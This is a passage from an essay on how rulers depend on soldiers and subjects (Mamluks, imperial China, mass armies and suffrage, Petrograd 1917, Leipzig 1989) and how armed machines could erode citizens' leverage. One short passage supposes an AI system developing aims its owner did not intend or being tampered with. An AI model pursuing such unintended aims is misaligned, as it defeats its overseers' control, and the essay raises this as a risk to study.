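The tax base shrank as well. Irrigation slowly makes soil salty without continued drainage, and Stasavage suggests that the Abbasids stopped paying for drainage partly because succession struggles diverted the money to their armies. By 918, nominal revenue from southern Iraq was about a third of its level a century earlier. The caliphs had bought their army when their state was rich, and the army's quarrels then helped to ruin the revenue that paid for it. This reverses the sequence in which a state weakens before it becomes strong.

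In Egypt the guards took power themselves. In the 1240s the sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who distrusted his relatives and their troops, bought many Kipchak Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea to serve as slave soldiers, or mamluks. He died in 1249, during a French crusade. The next year his mamluks killed his heir and then made one of their own the sultan. In 1260 the mamluk sultan Qutuz defeated a Mongol army in Palestine. On the way home another mamluk, Baybars, helped murder him and succeeded him. Humphreys (2005) calls this "a truly Hobbesian world" in *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate*.

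Being sultan was dangerous, but the state was far from weak. The mamluks stopped the Mongols, drove the last crusaders out of Syria and Palestine, and ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. The guards had gained the leverage that the notables had lost, and the ordinary Egyptians who paid for the state had hardly any say in how it was run.

The mamluks tried to stop themselves from turning into an ordinary nobility. In principle a mamluk's son could not join the elite regiments, so each generation had to come from abroad. This made the regime dependent on its suppliers, and sultans made treaties with the Byzantine emperor, who controlled the straits out of the Black Sea, to keep the slave ships coming. Officers received the taxes from a piece of land but did not own it, so their sons would inherit nothing. Many fathers would not accept this. They had been cut off from the families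 they were born into, but they started new ones and wanted the same things for them as other landholders did. The descendants of one sultan, Qalawun, held the throne for about a century. Blaydes (2018), in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt*, uses landholding data to show that land moved out of temporary, revocable grants for service. A common way to keep property in the family was to turn it into a religious endowment and appoint one's own descendants to manage it.

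### Ruling without officials

Soldiers can force a village to pay, but they can't easily tell how much it is able to pay. A ruler who knows the yield of one field knows them all if every field in the district is alike. When good and bad fields lie side by side, any farmer can claim that his is bad. A ruler who asks for too little loses revenue, while asking for too much may start a revolt or drive people away.

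Stasavage argues that rulers with this problem could either govern with a council, whose members knew the area and would help collect the tax in return for a say in policy, or build a bureaucracy to measure production. He calls the council system "early democracy", though in many places only a few people took part. It was more common in small societies, where people could get to meetings, and in places that unhappy subjects could leave. Rulers who needed their people to fight also had a reason to share power. In a sample of societies that anthropologists have studied, councils were about twice as common where warriors had great prestige as where they had none.

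According to a Cato Institute review of the book, that sample contains 186 societies from around the world, and more than half had local councils. Stasavage and Ali Ahmed used the sample to test the argument about information. For each society, they measured how much the calories the land could produce varied between nearby places, as a stand-in for how hard it was to guess what a farmer had grown. They also recorded whether the ruler shared power with a council and whether he had bureaucrats, meaning subordinates he had chosen from outside his family. About a third of the societies had bureaucrats.

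Among societies without bureaucrats, those with councils had considerably more varied land than those without councils, but among societies with bureaucrats this difference almost disappeared. This is what we would expect if officials could do the council's job. In the appendix to *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage list further checks, such as changing the size of the area around each society and allowing for the crops it grew. But these are still correlations, and societies with bureaucrats were usually also larger and richer, which could have affected their politics in other ways.

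Stasavage's account of technology fits the same argument. Chinese officials set tax rates using maps that recorded soil quality plot by plot. European rulers had nothing comparable until the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Philip the Fair, who ruled France from 1285 to 1314, had a reputation as a great centraliser, but he had only a few dozen permanent central officials and no permanent army. He raised money by negotiating with one local group after another.

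King John of England tried to raise taxes without negotiating. He took about 1 per cent of national output for most of his reign, then roughly tripled that share in the few years before 1215. His barons rebelled and forced him to accept Magna Carta, which required common counsel for certain taxes. Even John's highest demands were less than half the share that the Abbasids took from southern Iraq, and less than a third of the share that China's Song dynasty took. The emperors and caliphs had officials who could assess and collect such sums year after year, while John had sheriffs, and his barons could refuse his demands.

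### Whether consent or bureaucracy came first

Modern democracies have both assemblies and large bureaucracies, so one does not always displace the other. Stasavage argues that the order in which they develop matters. People who are already used to meeting and acting together when the officials arrive can share in controlling them. If the officials come first, the ruler has little reason to call a meeting, and his subjects have little practice in holding one.

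The caliphs inherited their officials from the Sasanian kings of Iran, who had created a land register, a census and a corps of tax collectors in Iraq after putting down an uprising in the sixth century. Arab armies conquered the region in the following century and took over the register and the staff. Stasavage points out that if they had come a hundred years earlier, there would have been no such bureaucracy to inherit. He cites the historian Patricia Crone, who counted thirteen occasions under the Umayyads, the dynasty before the Abbasids, when prominent people called for a council to choose the caliph. None of these calls restored the old practice. Representative assemblies might have let a consultative government work across thousands of miles, but Europeans took centuries to develop them, and the Arab conquerors had only decades.

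Spain moved away from governing with assemblies and later returned to it. Its Visigothic kings had little central administration and relied on councils of bishops to help raise revenue. Muslim armies completed their conquest in 711, and seven years later the caliph sent a governor, a large force and trained officials, who established a government that did not need such councils. The Christian kings who later retook the peninsula governed with assemblies again. Laws, religion and ruling families changed along with the officials, so this is not a clean test, but the pattern matches what Stasavage's argument predicts.

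A ruler who inherits a working state may still consult others. When William of Normandy conquered England in 1066, he acquired tax lists good enough to help him compile the Domesday Book, a survey of the kingdom's taxable wealth. He also acquired a tradition of royal councils more than a century old, which he continued because it was useful to him.

*The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* (Hariri 2012) partly supports the argument about order. Hariri found that early statehood outside Europe made later democracy less likely, but he attributes this to strong local states limiting what European colonisers could do, which kept out European institutions and ideas. His explanation is little evidence of whether the officials themselves had made councils unnecessary.

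Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026), in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, scored 40 cases from 31 past societies on how autocratic they were. They used written records and archaeological clues such as the size of the palace and whether there was an open space where people could gather. Dependence on outside revenue, such as mines, war booty, trade routes or slave estates, accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in the scores, and population for only 11 per cent. This fits the idea that rulers share power when they need their subjects' money. But in the 31 cases with information about officials, those with merit-based bureaucracies were *less* autocratic, and this accounted for 53 per cent of the variation.

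The two findings may be compatible. Stasavage and Ahmed counted officials the ruler had picked, while Feinman and colleagues gave high scores to officials who had earned their posts and worked under fixed rules. An official whose job depends on the ruler's favour makes a better substitute for a council than one who can refuse an improper order and keep his post. But the sample is small, and the researchers scored the cases themselves.

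### Safer emperors and a weaker state

Imperial China doesn't fit the pattern neatly, because it selected many of its officials by competitive examination and remained an autocracy. Wang (2022) finds in *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China* that the security of emperors and the strength of their state eventually moved in opposite directions.

Under the late Tang dynasty, in the ninth century, the chance that members of the elite would depose an emperor rose to almost 50 per cent. It was much lower after the Song dynasty began in 960, and by the eighteenth century the average emperor reigned for nearly 20 years. Meanwhile, tax revenue fell from over 15 per cent of the economy in the early Song to about 1 per cent under the Qing, China's last dynasty.

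Wang explains this by what he calls the sovereign's dilemma, in which an elite united enough to strengthen the state is also united enough to overthrow its ruler. Under the Tang, several hundred noble clans from all over the empire intermarried. They had a common interest in an effective central government, but they could also organise a coup. In the late ninth century, Huang Chao's rebellion physically destroyed this aristocracy. Song emperors expanded the examinations and filled the government with men from scattered local families who had fewer ties to one another. These men found it harder to plot together, but they also had less reason to want a strong central state, and they used their influence to protect their own districts from taxation.

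The Song emperor Shenzong, who came to the throne in 1067, backed a group of reformers who wanted to raise more revenue and strengthen the army against the nomads to the north. A minister advised him to keep people with opposing views in office too, so that no one would dare to do wrong. Shenzong followed this advice, which gave him more control over both sides but undermined the reforms. In the following century, the dynasty lost northern China to invaders.

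The dates are a problem for Wang's argument, because emperors became safer in the same dynasty in which taxation was highest. A strong state and a secure ruler therefore existed together for some time before the state declined. Other countries did not have to choose between the two either. *Ruler Survival in China, Europe, and the Islamic World* reports from Wang's data that the chance of a European ruler being deposed by elites also fell, from 46 per cent around 1000 to 30 per cent around 1800, and over those centuries England's government came to tax far more. It also suggests that Chinese emperors may have become safer as a by-product of the examination system, without ever deciding to weaken the state. Wang's evidence is stronger for the claim that the trade-off could occur than for the claim that rulers always face it.

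Doing without a powerful elite has a drawback, as the Taiping rebellion showed. When it broke out in 1850, the Qing court could not defeat it with regular troops and had to let provincial notables raise their own armies. The dynasty survived, but it again depended on the kind of men that its predecessors had worked to keep apart.

Ordinary people seldom killed Chinese rulers. Chen and Lin studied 1,948 rulers of 448 states between 1046 BCE and 1911. More than a third died unnaturally, a risk of nearly 3 per cent for each year on the throne. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4 per cent of these deaths, or about ten in three thousand years. Relatives, trusted ministers and invading armies caused the others. These figures understate the threat from peasants, because a revolt could wreck a dynasty without killing the emperor, as Huang Chao's did. But perfect control of the peasantry would have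 removed only a small part of the danger for most of these rulers.

### What would be different with machines

Once a sultan could buy an army, it hardly mattered if a landholder refused to send his men, so notables lost their leverage whatever the slave soldiers thought or wanted. Foreign police can have the same effect today, as in Bahrain in 2011, and so could armed machines. Rulers would still depend on suppliers, but for imported chips instead of slaves shipped from the Black Sea.

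Stasavage's argument about the order in which institutions develop may also apply. A government that buys a complete surveillance system from abroad is somewhat like the caliphs who took over the Sasanian tax office. It gets within a few years what another country built over generations, and its citizens may have had no time to work out how to control the system. A country where courts and a parliament already supervise the police has a better chance of supervising its use of surveillance.

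Unlike drones, mamluks had personal ambitions. A mamluk could want to become sultan, to secure land for his children, or to be paid better than a rival regiment. If machines simply obeyed, the main reason slave soldiers were dangerous to their masters would disappear. A ruler might also escape Wang's dilemma, because software could assess taxes in every county without forming marriage ties with other officials' families. On this point, the history probably makes automated repression look less secure for the ruler than it would be.

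That assumes nothing goes wrong with the machines. An AI system might develop aims in training that its owner did not intend, or someone might tamper with it. Al-Mu'tasim's successors could sometimes play one faction of soldiers off against another, but a thousand drones running the same software may all fail in the same way at once.

The people who command the machines would still have families and ambitions. An emperor with an automated guard would still have brothers, sons and ministers, and he would have to show at least one of them how to command it in case he fell ill.

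## Mass armies and the vote since 1789

A medieval sultan could buy a few thousand good soldiers abroad instead of relying on men supplied by his landholders, but a European government in 1914 needed millions of soldiers, far more than it could buy. Many historians and political scientists think this need helped ordinary people win the vote, because a government that asks most of its young men to risk their lives has to offer them something in return. If they are right, machines that fight wars and police crowds might undo some of the political gains that mass armies helped ordinary people win.

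### Cheap weapons and large armies

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski gave the argument its best-known form in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He used the term "military participation ratio" for the share of the population that serves in the armed forces. He argued that societies with a high ratio tend to be more equal because their rulers need many people to cooperate. Where a small, specialised force does the fighting, he thought, whoever controls it gains power over everyone else. But in a passage that History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) reproduces, he expected better transport and the growing advantage of organised armies over unarmed civilians to make it "fairly easy" to subdue the world's population.

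George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb*, an essay of October 1945, that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. Almost any country could make muskets, which helped the American and French revolutions succeed. Rifles were more complex but cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. Orwell thought that every later development had favoured the state, and that the atomic bomb might complete the process by leaving the exploited with no power to revolt.

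That forecast was inaccurate. Over the next thirty years most European colonies became independent, some after guerrilla wars. A government can't use an atomic bomb on a rebellious province it wants to keep, so the weapon that matters most between great powers may be of very little use to a ruler against his own subjects.

Orwell and Andreski also had different kinds of power in mind. Orwell meant people's power to fight the state with cheap weapons, while Andreski meant their power to refuse to fight for it. A cheap armed drone could help rebels and also let the government manage with fewer soldiers. People would then be better able to fight the state but would lose the power that came from refusing to serve it.

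The 2026 version of the argument, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, begins with the familiar story that armoured horsemen favoured aristocracies until guns gave the advantage back to large numbers of men. It then suggests that future wars will depend on mass-produced smart weapons and on knowing where the enemy is. A state might be able to make all the weapons it needs whether or not its people support it. Robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and control of automated infrastructure might matter more than taxes on labour.

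Commenters disagreed about both the history and the forecast. One argued that democracy came from a well-trained middle class of soldiers, such as the heavy infantry of Athens, who were numerous enough to need a vote and rich enough to organise. The same commenter thought interchangeable peasants with guns would not have had the same effect. Another credited the trireme, a warship whose skilled rowers came mostly from the middle and lower classes. Both explanations fit Andreski's theory, because in each case the city needed these men to fight and so had to please them.

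The first commenter described two possible futures. If the best weapon is a small drone flown by a young engineer, states will have to win the loyalty of a large class of such people. If it is an AI model that costs billions, they will need to please only some technology leaders and a few thousand engineers or more. A third commenter doubted that Ukraine supports the essay at all, because drones and riflemen fight side by side there, and drones have reduced the importance of expensive armour more than that of infantry.

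### How armies grew and shrank

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) presents figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table gives averages for the years when these countries were at war.

| Century | Average size of forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
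| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They then looked for changes in army size at three dates. The French Revolution of 1789 made no clear difference across the thirteen countries. After 1859, when France first made significant use of railways in a war, armies were on average about two million men larger, and the share of the population in uniform was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, when cruise missiles became practical, armies shrank by about 1.2 million men and the share fell by 2.0 points.

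Food supply explains the first change. Before the railway, an army mostly ate what it could find along its route, and a million men in one place would soon have starved. Even after revolutionary France called up the whole nation in 1793, its army peaked the next year at 732,000 soldiers, twice its largest army of the 1740s but only 2.7 per cent of the population. In the First World War France mobilised over five million men, more than 15 per cent. The call-up of 1793 was also a brief emergency measure, and Napoleon went back to letting rich men pay for substitutes. Most of the great powers made conscription universal much later: Austria in 1868, Russia in 1874, France fully in 1905 and Britain in 1916. Prussia did so in 1813, at least on paper.

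The evidence on railways is stronger than the evidence on missiles. When Onorato and colleagues left out both world wars, the link between railways and army size mostly remained, while the link with missiles disappeared. Great powers have fought few wars since 1970, and nuclear weapons may also have made large armies less useful. Whatever the cause, these governments already need far fewer people for war than they once did, so the decades since 1970 are a partial test of what automated force might do.

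### Why pay soldiers with votes?

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that a rich elite may offer soldiers the vote, rather than money, to make them fight hard against an invasion. Soldiers have reason to doubt a promise of money because the elite will be tempted to stop paying once peace seems secure. Elites have the same commitment problem when they make promises to prevent a revolt.

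In a simplified example with invented numbers, the elite earns 100 a year and has to pay the soldiers 10 a year to make them fight well. If it stops paying, it will lose the next war and a share D of its income for ever. It values next year's income 5 per cent less than this year's. If the chance of war each year is p, the elite gains by breaking its promise whenever D is below 0.1 × (0.05 + p)/p. This limit is 15 per cent of its income if the yearly chance of war is 10 per cent, but 60 per cent if the chance is 1 per cent.

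So if defeat would cost the elite less than 15 per cent of its income, it gives the soldiers nothing. If defeat would cost more than 60 per cent, it will keep paying even when war is unlikely, and the soldiers can trust it without having the vote. Between those limits, it would pay while war is likely and stop later. The soldiers expect this, so promises of money won't persuade them. The vote might persuade them, because the elite would grant it in the dangerous years after a war, when it may soon need them again, and could not easily take it back later. This simplified account treats each level of danger as permanent and assumes that the vote costs the elite no more than the payments would. The full model is more complicated but has the same pattern, with democracy most likely when the threat from abroad is moderate.

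Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Germany introduced pensions while Britain extended the vote. Prussia had no natural borders and faced a severe threat. It abolished serfdom after Napoleon crushed its army in 1806, and Bismarck introduced sickness insurance in 1883 and pensions in 1889. But Prussia's three-class voting system kept the elite in charge until the end of the First World War. The sea protected Britain, where Parliament increased the electorate from 8 million to 21 million in 1918. France is a problem for this explanation because it had a land border with Germany but gave all men the vote in 1848, decades before it conscripted all of them. Nobody has a measure of "moderate" threat that would let us classify these countries without already knowing what happened in them.

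*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tests this more systematically. It covers 1,371 country-years in which some men still had no vote. In 47 of them, the country extended the vote to men of further social classes. After allowing for income, urbanisation, inequality and oil, the paper estimates the yearly chance of an extension at about 1.5 per cent in countries without conscription, whether or not they were at war. With conscription, the chance was 2.3 per cent in peacetime and 11.9 per cent in wartime.

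Conscription alone therefore made little difference. It seems to have mattered when conscripts were being asked to risk their lives. Ingesson and colleagues also tested whether governments made concessions mainly because they feared armed men coming home. In that case, conscription should have led to wider democratic change just after wars, but they found no such effect. Conscription also failed to protect democracies from coups. Argentina had it when its army overthrew elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976. The data include only 47 extensions of the vote, so the wartime figure must rest on few cases, but it is the best evidence there is for a bargain between governments and soldiers.

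Governments offered more than votes. Ingesson and colleagues cite Scheve and Stasavage, who argue that the steep taxes on the rich in the twentieth century were compensation for the sacrifices of soldiers in the world wars. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918, though governments also needed the money. By 1925 the American rate had fallen to 25 per cent, while the British men who had gained the vote in 1918 still had it. We would expect this if votes are harder to take back than money.

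A government can also try to change what people want. In an abstract posted on Marginal Revolution (*Nation-building, nationalism, and wars*, 2017), Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni argue that elites who needed mass armies provided more public services and took less for themselves, but also tried to make the population more alike and more loyal to the nation. Conscripts who believe the nation is theirs may fight for it even if they cannot vote.

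### Petrograd, February 1917

The bargain over votes concerns soldiers needed against a foreign enemy, but the government in Petrograd, then the Russian capital, needed soldiers against its own people. Brewminate, a history website, puts the police and Cossacks in the city at 12,000, backed by at least 150,000 soldiers. Many of the soldiers were wartime reservists. Leon Trotsky writes in his history of the revolution that such men were nothing like the old regular army, but that nobody expected a revolution when the protests began. The dates below follow the Russian calendar of the time, which was 13 days behind the Western one.

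On Thursday 23 February, International Women's Day, women from the textile mills went on strike and marched for bread. The authorities sent extra flour to some large bakeries, posted troops at key points and gave the Cossacks whips. They relaxed when the next morning was quiet, but the crowds came back. By Saturday, students and middle-class people had joined the workers in the city centre, and the soldiers were reluctant to clear the streets. Spartacus Educational's *Russian Revolution* quotes an account of women on Nevsky Prospect who called on the soldiers to put up their bayonets and join them. The soldiers glanced at one another, then one slowly raised his bayonet above the marchers' shoulders, and the crowd applauded.

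On Sunday 26 February the troops received orders to shoot, and they killed or wounded hundreds of people that day. Part of the Pavlovsky Regiment mutinied in protest that afternoon, but the authorities disarmed the men and locked up the ringleaders. A training company of the Volynsky Regiment had fired on a crowd in Znamenskaya Square, and that night its men decided not to do so again.

Early on Monday, soldiers of the Volynsky Regiment killed their commander when he came to the barracks. Theirs was the first regiment to mutiny, and they went to the neighbouring barracks to bring out others. The city's military commander sent about 1,000 men against them, but this force dispersed during the day. Crowds opened the prisons. By evening, 66,700 of the garrison's 150,000 soldiers, about 44 per cent, had joined the mutiny. The tsar abdicated three days later.

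The Pavlovsky men had failed on Sunday with much the same grievance as the men who succeeded on Monday, as one would expect of a cascade. Russia had seen far more mutinies in late 1905, yet the government survived. *Mutiny amid Repression*, a history of the army in 1905 and 1906, counts 211 in the last months of 1905, including 86 in the second half of November but only 16 in the second half of December. The government's 60,000 Cossacks could not have saved it alone, but the garrisons in European Russia obeyed orders again and put down the revolution. The tsar had promised an elected parliament in October 1905, before the mutinies peaked. In June 1907, with the army obedient again, he dissolved it and rewrote the electoral law to favour landowners.

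Armed machines would have made the most difference on that Monday morning. The Volynsky men had a night to think about having fired on the crowd, but drones would have fired again if their operators had told them to. The government would not have had to replace all 150,000 soldiers. A few thousand reliable machines near the Volynsky barracks might have stopped the mutiny while it was still small, although the wavering among soldiers on Saturday suggests that another regiment could have started one.

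The mutineers were able to bring down the tsar but could not determine what replaced him. The Bolsheviks seized power shortly before Russians elected a Constituent Assembly in November 1917, and they shut the assembly down in January 1918 after a single sitting. They then conscripted an army of millions and ruled without free elections for seventy years.

### Guns without votes, and votes without guns

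Theories that trace democracy to the gun have trouble explaining the dates. As one commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* pointed out, longbows, pikes and firearms had clearly ended the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, and democracy did not follow. Orwell could reply that early guns were poor weapons and hard to make, but the kings of France and Prussia equipped their armies with good flintlocks for most of the eighteenth century and remained absolute monarchs. They owned the muskets and powder, paid the soldiers and controlled the officers. Railways fit the dates better, because universal conscription and most of the great extensions of the vote in Europe came after them. However, many white American men had the vote by the 1830s, when the United States had few railways and a tiny army.

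An automated weapon is therefore democratic only if people can afford it, get it, supply it and organise themselves to use it. Rebels in Myanmar have made good use of cheap drones since the 2021 coup, but so has the army they are fighting.

Women's suffrage is harder to explain with Andreski's theory. Women won the vote in New Zealand in 1893 and in Finland in 1906 without having served in a mass army. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and votes for women, which they took as a sign that their result for men was not a coincidence. Ticchi and Vindigni argue that women earned the vote through war work. President Wilson told the Senate in 1918 that women's suffrage was essential to winning the war, and some American campaigners threatened to do less for the war effort without it. But the British act of 1918 gave the vote only to women over 30 who met a property qualification,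 which excluded many of the young women who had made shells. Frenchwomen also worked in munitions factories during the First World War but did not get the vote until 1944.

So a large group can gain political rights even if the state has little need of them as soldiers. This should make us less sure that people will lose their rights when robots take over the fighting. It is weaker evidence about a population that nobody needs for anything, because women did much of the work that kept these countries running and could often persuade men who already had votes.

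The record since governments stopped needing mass armies is also encouraging. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither has taken the vote away from the classes that used to supply most of the soldiers. One explanation is that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Once most adults can vote, a politician who proposes to disenfranchise them will probably lose the next election, and parties, courts and newspapers have reasons to oppose the change.

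That protection failed for Black Americans in the South. About the time that General William Sherman said "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot", the Fifteenth Amendment gave Black men the vote, partly in recognition of their service in the Civil War. After federal troops withdrew from the South, white state governments took the vote away from most of them through devices such as whites-only primaries, which the Supreme Court did not finally strike down until 1944. The amendment remained in the Constitution, but for decades nobody with enough force to uphold it was willing to do so. If a government controlled automated police, even a majority might have rights that nobody with enough force would uphold.

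The other explanation is that democracies survived because their governments still needed people in other ways. After its last conscripts went home, Britain still relied on miners, nurses, taxpayers and police officers, who could cause trouble by refusing to cooperate. If this explanation is right, the end of conscription tested only whether democracies could survive citizens' loss of military leverage. Automated armies alone might do limited damage to an established democracy, but the danger would be much greater if machines also replaced the police and most workers.

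Citizens may already have lost some leverage over foreign policy. The draft helped turn many American families against the war in Vietnam. The United States later fought in Afghanistan for twenty years with volunteers, and most voters could ignore the war for much of that time.

Autocracies raised mass armies too, often giving little in return. More than 30 million people served in the Soviet forces during the Second World War, but their country held no competitive national election until 1989. The sociologist Yagil Levy calls a group's ability to turn military service into rights "convertibility", and argues that it varies a great deal between societies. Where convertibility was always low, people never gained the vote in exchange for service, so automating the army would not end such a bargain. It would, however, protect the ruler against a mutiny like the one in Petrograd in 1917.

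Poorer autocracies may never reach the point where such a bargain is possible. *Jumping the Gun* (Hariri and Wingender, 2023) traces the spread of 29 military technologies useful for repression across all independent countries between 1820 and 2010. These technologies spread from Western Europe and the United States faster than economic development did, and their rapid spread made democratisation less likely. Rulers could import modern weapons before their countries had the educated and prosperous populations that might have demanded a share of power. If armed robots spread in the same way, some rulers will be able to buy them before they have ever needed anything from most of their people.

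## East Germany in 1989

East Germany's communist government lost control between early October and early November 1989, although it ran one of the densest surveillance systems on record and none of its regiments mutinied. The Russian tsar, by contrast, fell in 1917 because soldiers in his capital mutinied. East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic, had 16.4 million people and grew out of the Soviet occupation zone after the Second World War. The Socialist Unity Party (SED) governed it, and the Soviet Union kept more than 300,000 soldiers there.

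### What the Stasi knew

The government founded the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, in 1950 and enlarged it after an uprising in June 1953. According to BStU, the agency that kept the Stasi's files after reunification, it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators by 1988, or one employee for every 180 people and one collaborator for every 87. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) gives lower figures for the 1980s, about 85,000 and 142,000, but even by that count about one person in 75 worked for the Stasi in some way.

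Most informers were ordinary people who kept their jobs and reported on friends, colleagues and neighbours. Stasi officers chose them and generally turned away volunteers. The Stasi preferred quiet punishments to trials. It spread half-true stories to ruin critics' reputations, and students under suspicion might lose their university places.

In a report of 1 June 1989, the Stasi counted about 160 opposition groups, 150 of them working under the protection of the churches. It estimated that the groups involved about 2,500 people in total, about 600 of them in leading positions. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, these figures are more reliable than the report's political judgements. Police could have arrested 600 people in a night, but the government probably held back partly because it relied on West German loans and cared about its reputation abroad.

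The opposition grew quickly that autumn, but the Stasi kept track of it. In *Herbst ’89 im Blick der Stasi*, an edition of the Stasi's secret reports to the party leadership, Münkel (2024) describes how the agency placed informers in all the new groups and tapped many of their leaders' telephones. It knew who was meeting whom and what they planned to do next. The Stasi often blamed Western infiltration in its reports, but in those on the public mood it also listed shortages, censorship, the ban on travel and the appeal of Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union, which are much the same causes historians give today.

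The Stasi's central evaluation office wrote 239 reports on domestic affairs in 1989. Erich Honecker, the party leader, received 50 of them before he lost power, and his handwritten marks show that he looked at them. Yet the minutes of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, directly mention a Stasi report in only one meeting that year. Münkel concludes that a lack of information did not cause the leadership's failure to respond.

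### The plan for Leipzig

East Germans could also withhold their presence by leaving the country. About 2.7 million left between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. After that, only about 0.1 per cent of the population got out each year. In the summer of 1989, Hungary, a communist ally, opened its border with Austria, and thousands of East Germans escaped that way. Many of those who stayed began to protest.

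In Leipzig, the country's second city, people gathered on Mondays for peace prayers, and from 25 September they marched afterwards. Up to 20,000 people took part on 2 October. *October 2, 1989*, by the Museum in der Runden Ecke, describes how they broke through one police line and then met a second, whose officers had helmets, shields, batons and dogs. In Dresden, police and soldiers fought with would-be emigrants on 4 and 5 October. On 7 October, the state's fortieth anniversary, Leipzig police broke up a crowd of about 4,000, using a water cannon for the first time. The government was willing to hurt protesters, but it had not yet ordered anyone to shoot at them.

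Hertle reconstructs the events of the next Monday, 9 October, in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. The day before, Honecker had told the party's district leaders to prevent further unrest "from the outset". Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, put all his staff on full alert and told them to carry their pistols at all times. The Leipzig police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, had about 8,000 police, Stasi men, soldiers and factory militiamen. The party sent another 5,000 members and state employees to argue with the protesters. The plan was to stop a march from forming. If that failed, the security forces would split it up, surround the parts and arrest the ringleaders.

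The authorities also tried to frighten people into staying home. On 6 October the local newspaper printed a letter in which a militia commander promised to defend socialism, "if need be, with weapon in hand". By Monday, people in the city had learned that hospitals were clearing wards and preparing extra blood, according to Chronik der Wende's *Monday, 9. October 1989*.

That afternoon the conductor Kurt Masur met three local party secretaries, a church official and a well-known writer. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the secretaries could not dispute his warning that shooting might lead to civil war. By 4.30 the group had agreed on an appeal for calm and a promise of dialogue, which went out over the radio and in the churches. This publicly committed the three party secretaries to a peaceful evening.

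### Who decided not to attack

Thousands of people went to prayers in four churches at five o'clock while others filled the city centre. East German television had set up a line that carried live pictures, without sound, to the Interior Ministry's operations room in Berlin. Within a quarter of an hour the staff there saw tens of thousands of people arrive from every direction. Between 6.15 and 6.30 more than 70,000 people began to march round the ring road, although the police had expected at most 50,000.

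At 6.35 Straßenburg asked the interior minister, Friedrich Dickel, for a decision, and Dickel agreed that the forces should protect themselves instead of attacking. The police had rehearsed breaking up a march only the day before, but the ministry's chief of staff, Karl-Heinz Wagner, later said there had been no way to push so many people off the road.

Helmut Hackenberg, the party's acting secretary in Leipzig, then ordered the forces not to act unless marchers attacked them or public buildings. He had telephoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station as planned. By the time Krenz called back, the marchers had passed the station.

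Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the retreat. The Museum in der Runden Ecke says that Straßenburg suggested it and that Hackenberg ordered it on his own because he could not reach Honecker. Krenz's supporters later claimed that he had prevented bloodshed, but in Hertle's chronology his call came too late to matter. The decision seems to have lain mainly with Straßenburg, Dickel and Hackenberg, who could see the crowd in person or on a screen. Honecker had told them to prevent a march but not what to do if 70,000 people marched anyway.

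They had good reasons to hold back. Marchers outnumbered the security forces by almost nine to one and gave them no excuse to attack. Civil rights activists had handed out 30,000 leaflets asking both sides to avoid violence, and the crowd chanted "No violence!" The forces were also less reliable than they looked on paper. One militia battalion arrived at full strength, but five smaller units had only 40 to 58 per cent of their men. According to Hertle, the missing men had stayed at home or changed sides. The next day the police's political department reported that many in the ranks believed police methods could no longer deal with the protests.

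In Leipzig, militiamen stayed away and their commanders chose not to attack. Armed machines could have replaced the missing militiamen, but someone would still have had to order them to fire. Nobody ordered the police to fire, so we can't tell how many would have obeyed.

### From Leipzig to the Wall

West German television, which most East Germans could receive, showed the march, and people across the country learned that 70,000 protesters had gone home unharmed. This started a cascade of the kind Kuran describes, in which every peaceful march made the next look safer. The Politburo replaced Honecker with Krenz on 18 October. The largest demonstration took place in East Berlin on 4 November.

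The Stasi kept reporting. On 30 October it advised that suppressing New Forum, the largest of the new groups, would not help stabilise the country. On 6 November it told Krenz that people thought the party leadership had finally lost their trust, and that even senior officials and managers were demanding the truth about the economy. On 7 November, as the government was resigning, the Stasi delivered its regular quarterly statistics on border crossings.

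Two days later the leadership approved new travel rules, which it hoped would let people leave in an orderly way. Günter Schabowski, a Politburo member, read them out near the end of a televised press conference. He did not know they were meant to start the next day, so when a journalist asked when they took effect, he said immediately. Crowds went to the crossings in Berlin, where the guards had no new orders. At about 11.30 that night Harald Jäger, the Stasi officer running passport control at Bornholmer Straße, gave up waiting for useful instructions and opened the barrier. In *The Fall of the Wall*, a study based on archives and about 200 interviews, Hertle calls the outcome the regime's "unintended self-dissolution".

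Jäger could have used force, and the Stasi, which employed him, knew more about East Germans than perhaps any government had known about its people. Thousands of people stood in front of him, and his superiors would neither let them through nor tell him to shoot.

### Berlin in 1953 and Beijing in 1989

The party had survived a larger shock with much less information. In June 1953 building workers in East Berlin went on strike against higher work quotas, and the next day strikes and protests spread to hundreds of towns. The young Stasi had not expected this, and the East German police lost control. Soviet commanders declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into the streets. The government announced 25 deaths. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994) cites archive material suggesting that hundreds may have died, while later research has confirmed at least 55.

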